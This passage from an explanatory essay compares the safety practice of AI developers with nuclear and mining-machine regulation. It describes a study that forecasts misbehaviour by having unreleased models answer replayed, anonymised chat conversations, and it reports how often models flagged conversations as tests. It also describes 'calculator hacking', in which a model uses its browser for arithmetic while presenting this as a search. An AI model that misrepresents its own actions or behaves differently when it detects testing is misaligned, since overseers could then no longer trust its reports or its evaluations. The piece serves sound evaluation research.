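Nuclear regulators have already faced parts of this problem, since fallout crosses borders and a large release of radiation could harm people who never used the electricity. AI therefore differs only in degree in how much harm it could do and how many strangers it could affect. The lack of a probability estimate is closer to a difference in kind, because nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable rates for the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. ALARP is still useful for smaller, more frequent harms that a developer can count, such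 as forms submitted without permission.

### What a hosted model makes easier

Some of these differences narrow when a machine uses learned perception. Nobody can list every way a person might appear to a tractor's camera, and much of a detector's test record no longer applies after it is retrained. Machine manufacturers therefore have no finished solution for AI developers to copy. Their problem is still easier, because a person detector performs a single task that engineers can test with a mannequin.

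AI developers also have advantages that truck manufacturers lack. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. Withdrawing an autonomous truck may require someone to reach the pit or park a loaded truck on a ramp. The AI developer can often restore the previous model, although systems at businesses that rely on the newer one may fail without warning.

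A chat model can also be tested much faster than a mining machine. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for misbehaviour. This resembles shadow running at a mine, because the new model's replies never reach a user. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. A mine running 100 mannequin trials a day would need about 36 years to do as many tests.

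The method also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. The copies of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The method is harder to apply to agents, because they change files and websites as they work. But when OpenAI gave its simulator extra material, such as the code as it stood at the time, a model trying to tell real work from simulated work did no better than chance.

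The researchers used the results to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts' accuracy. Across several models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed substantially, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Overall, though, the method did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

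The worst forecast, for a behavior called "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but a developer could underestimate a more harmful behavior by just as much.

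Such forecasts are harder for outsiders to check because OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 using OpenAI's own recent data. An outside evaluator could therefore already make a rough forecast for an unreleased chatbot if the developer gave them access to the model.
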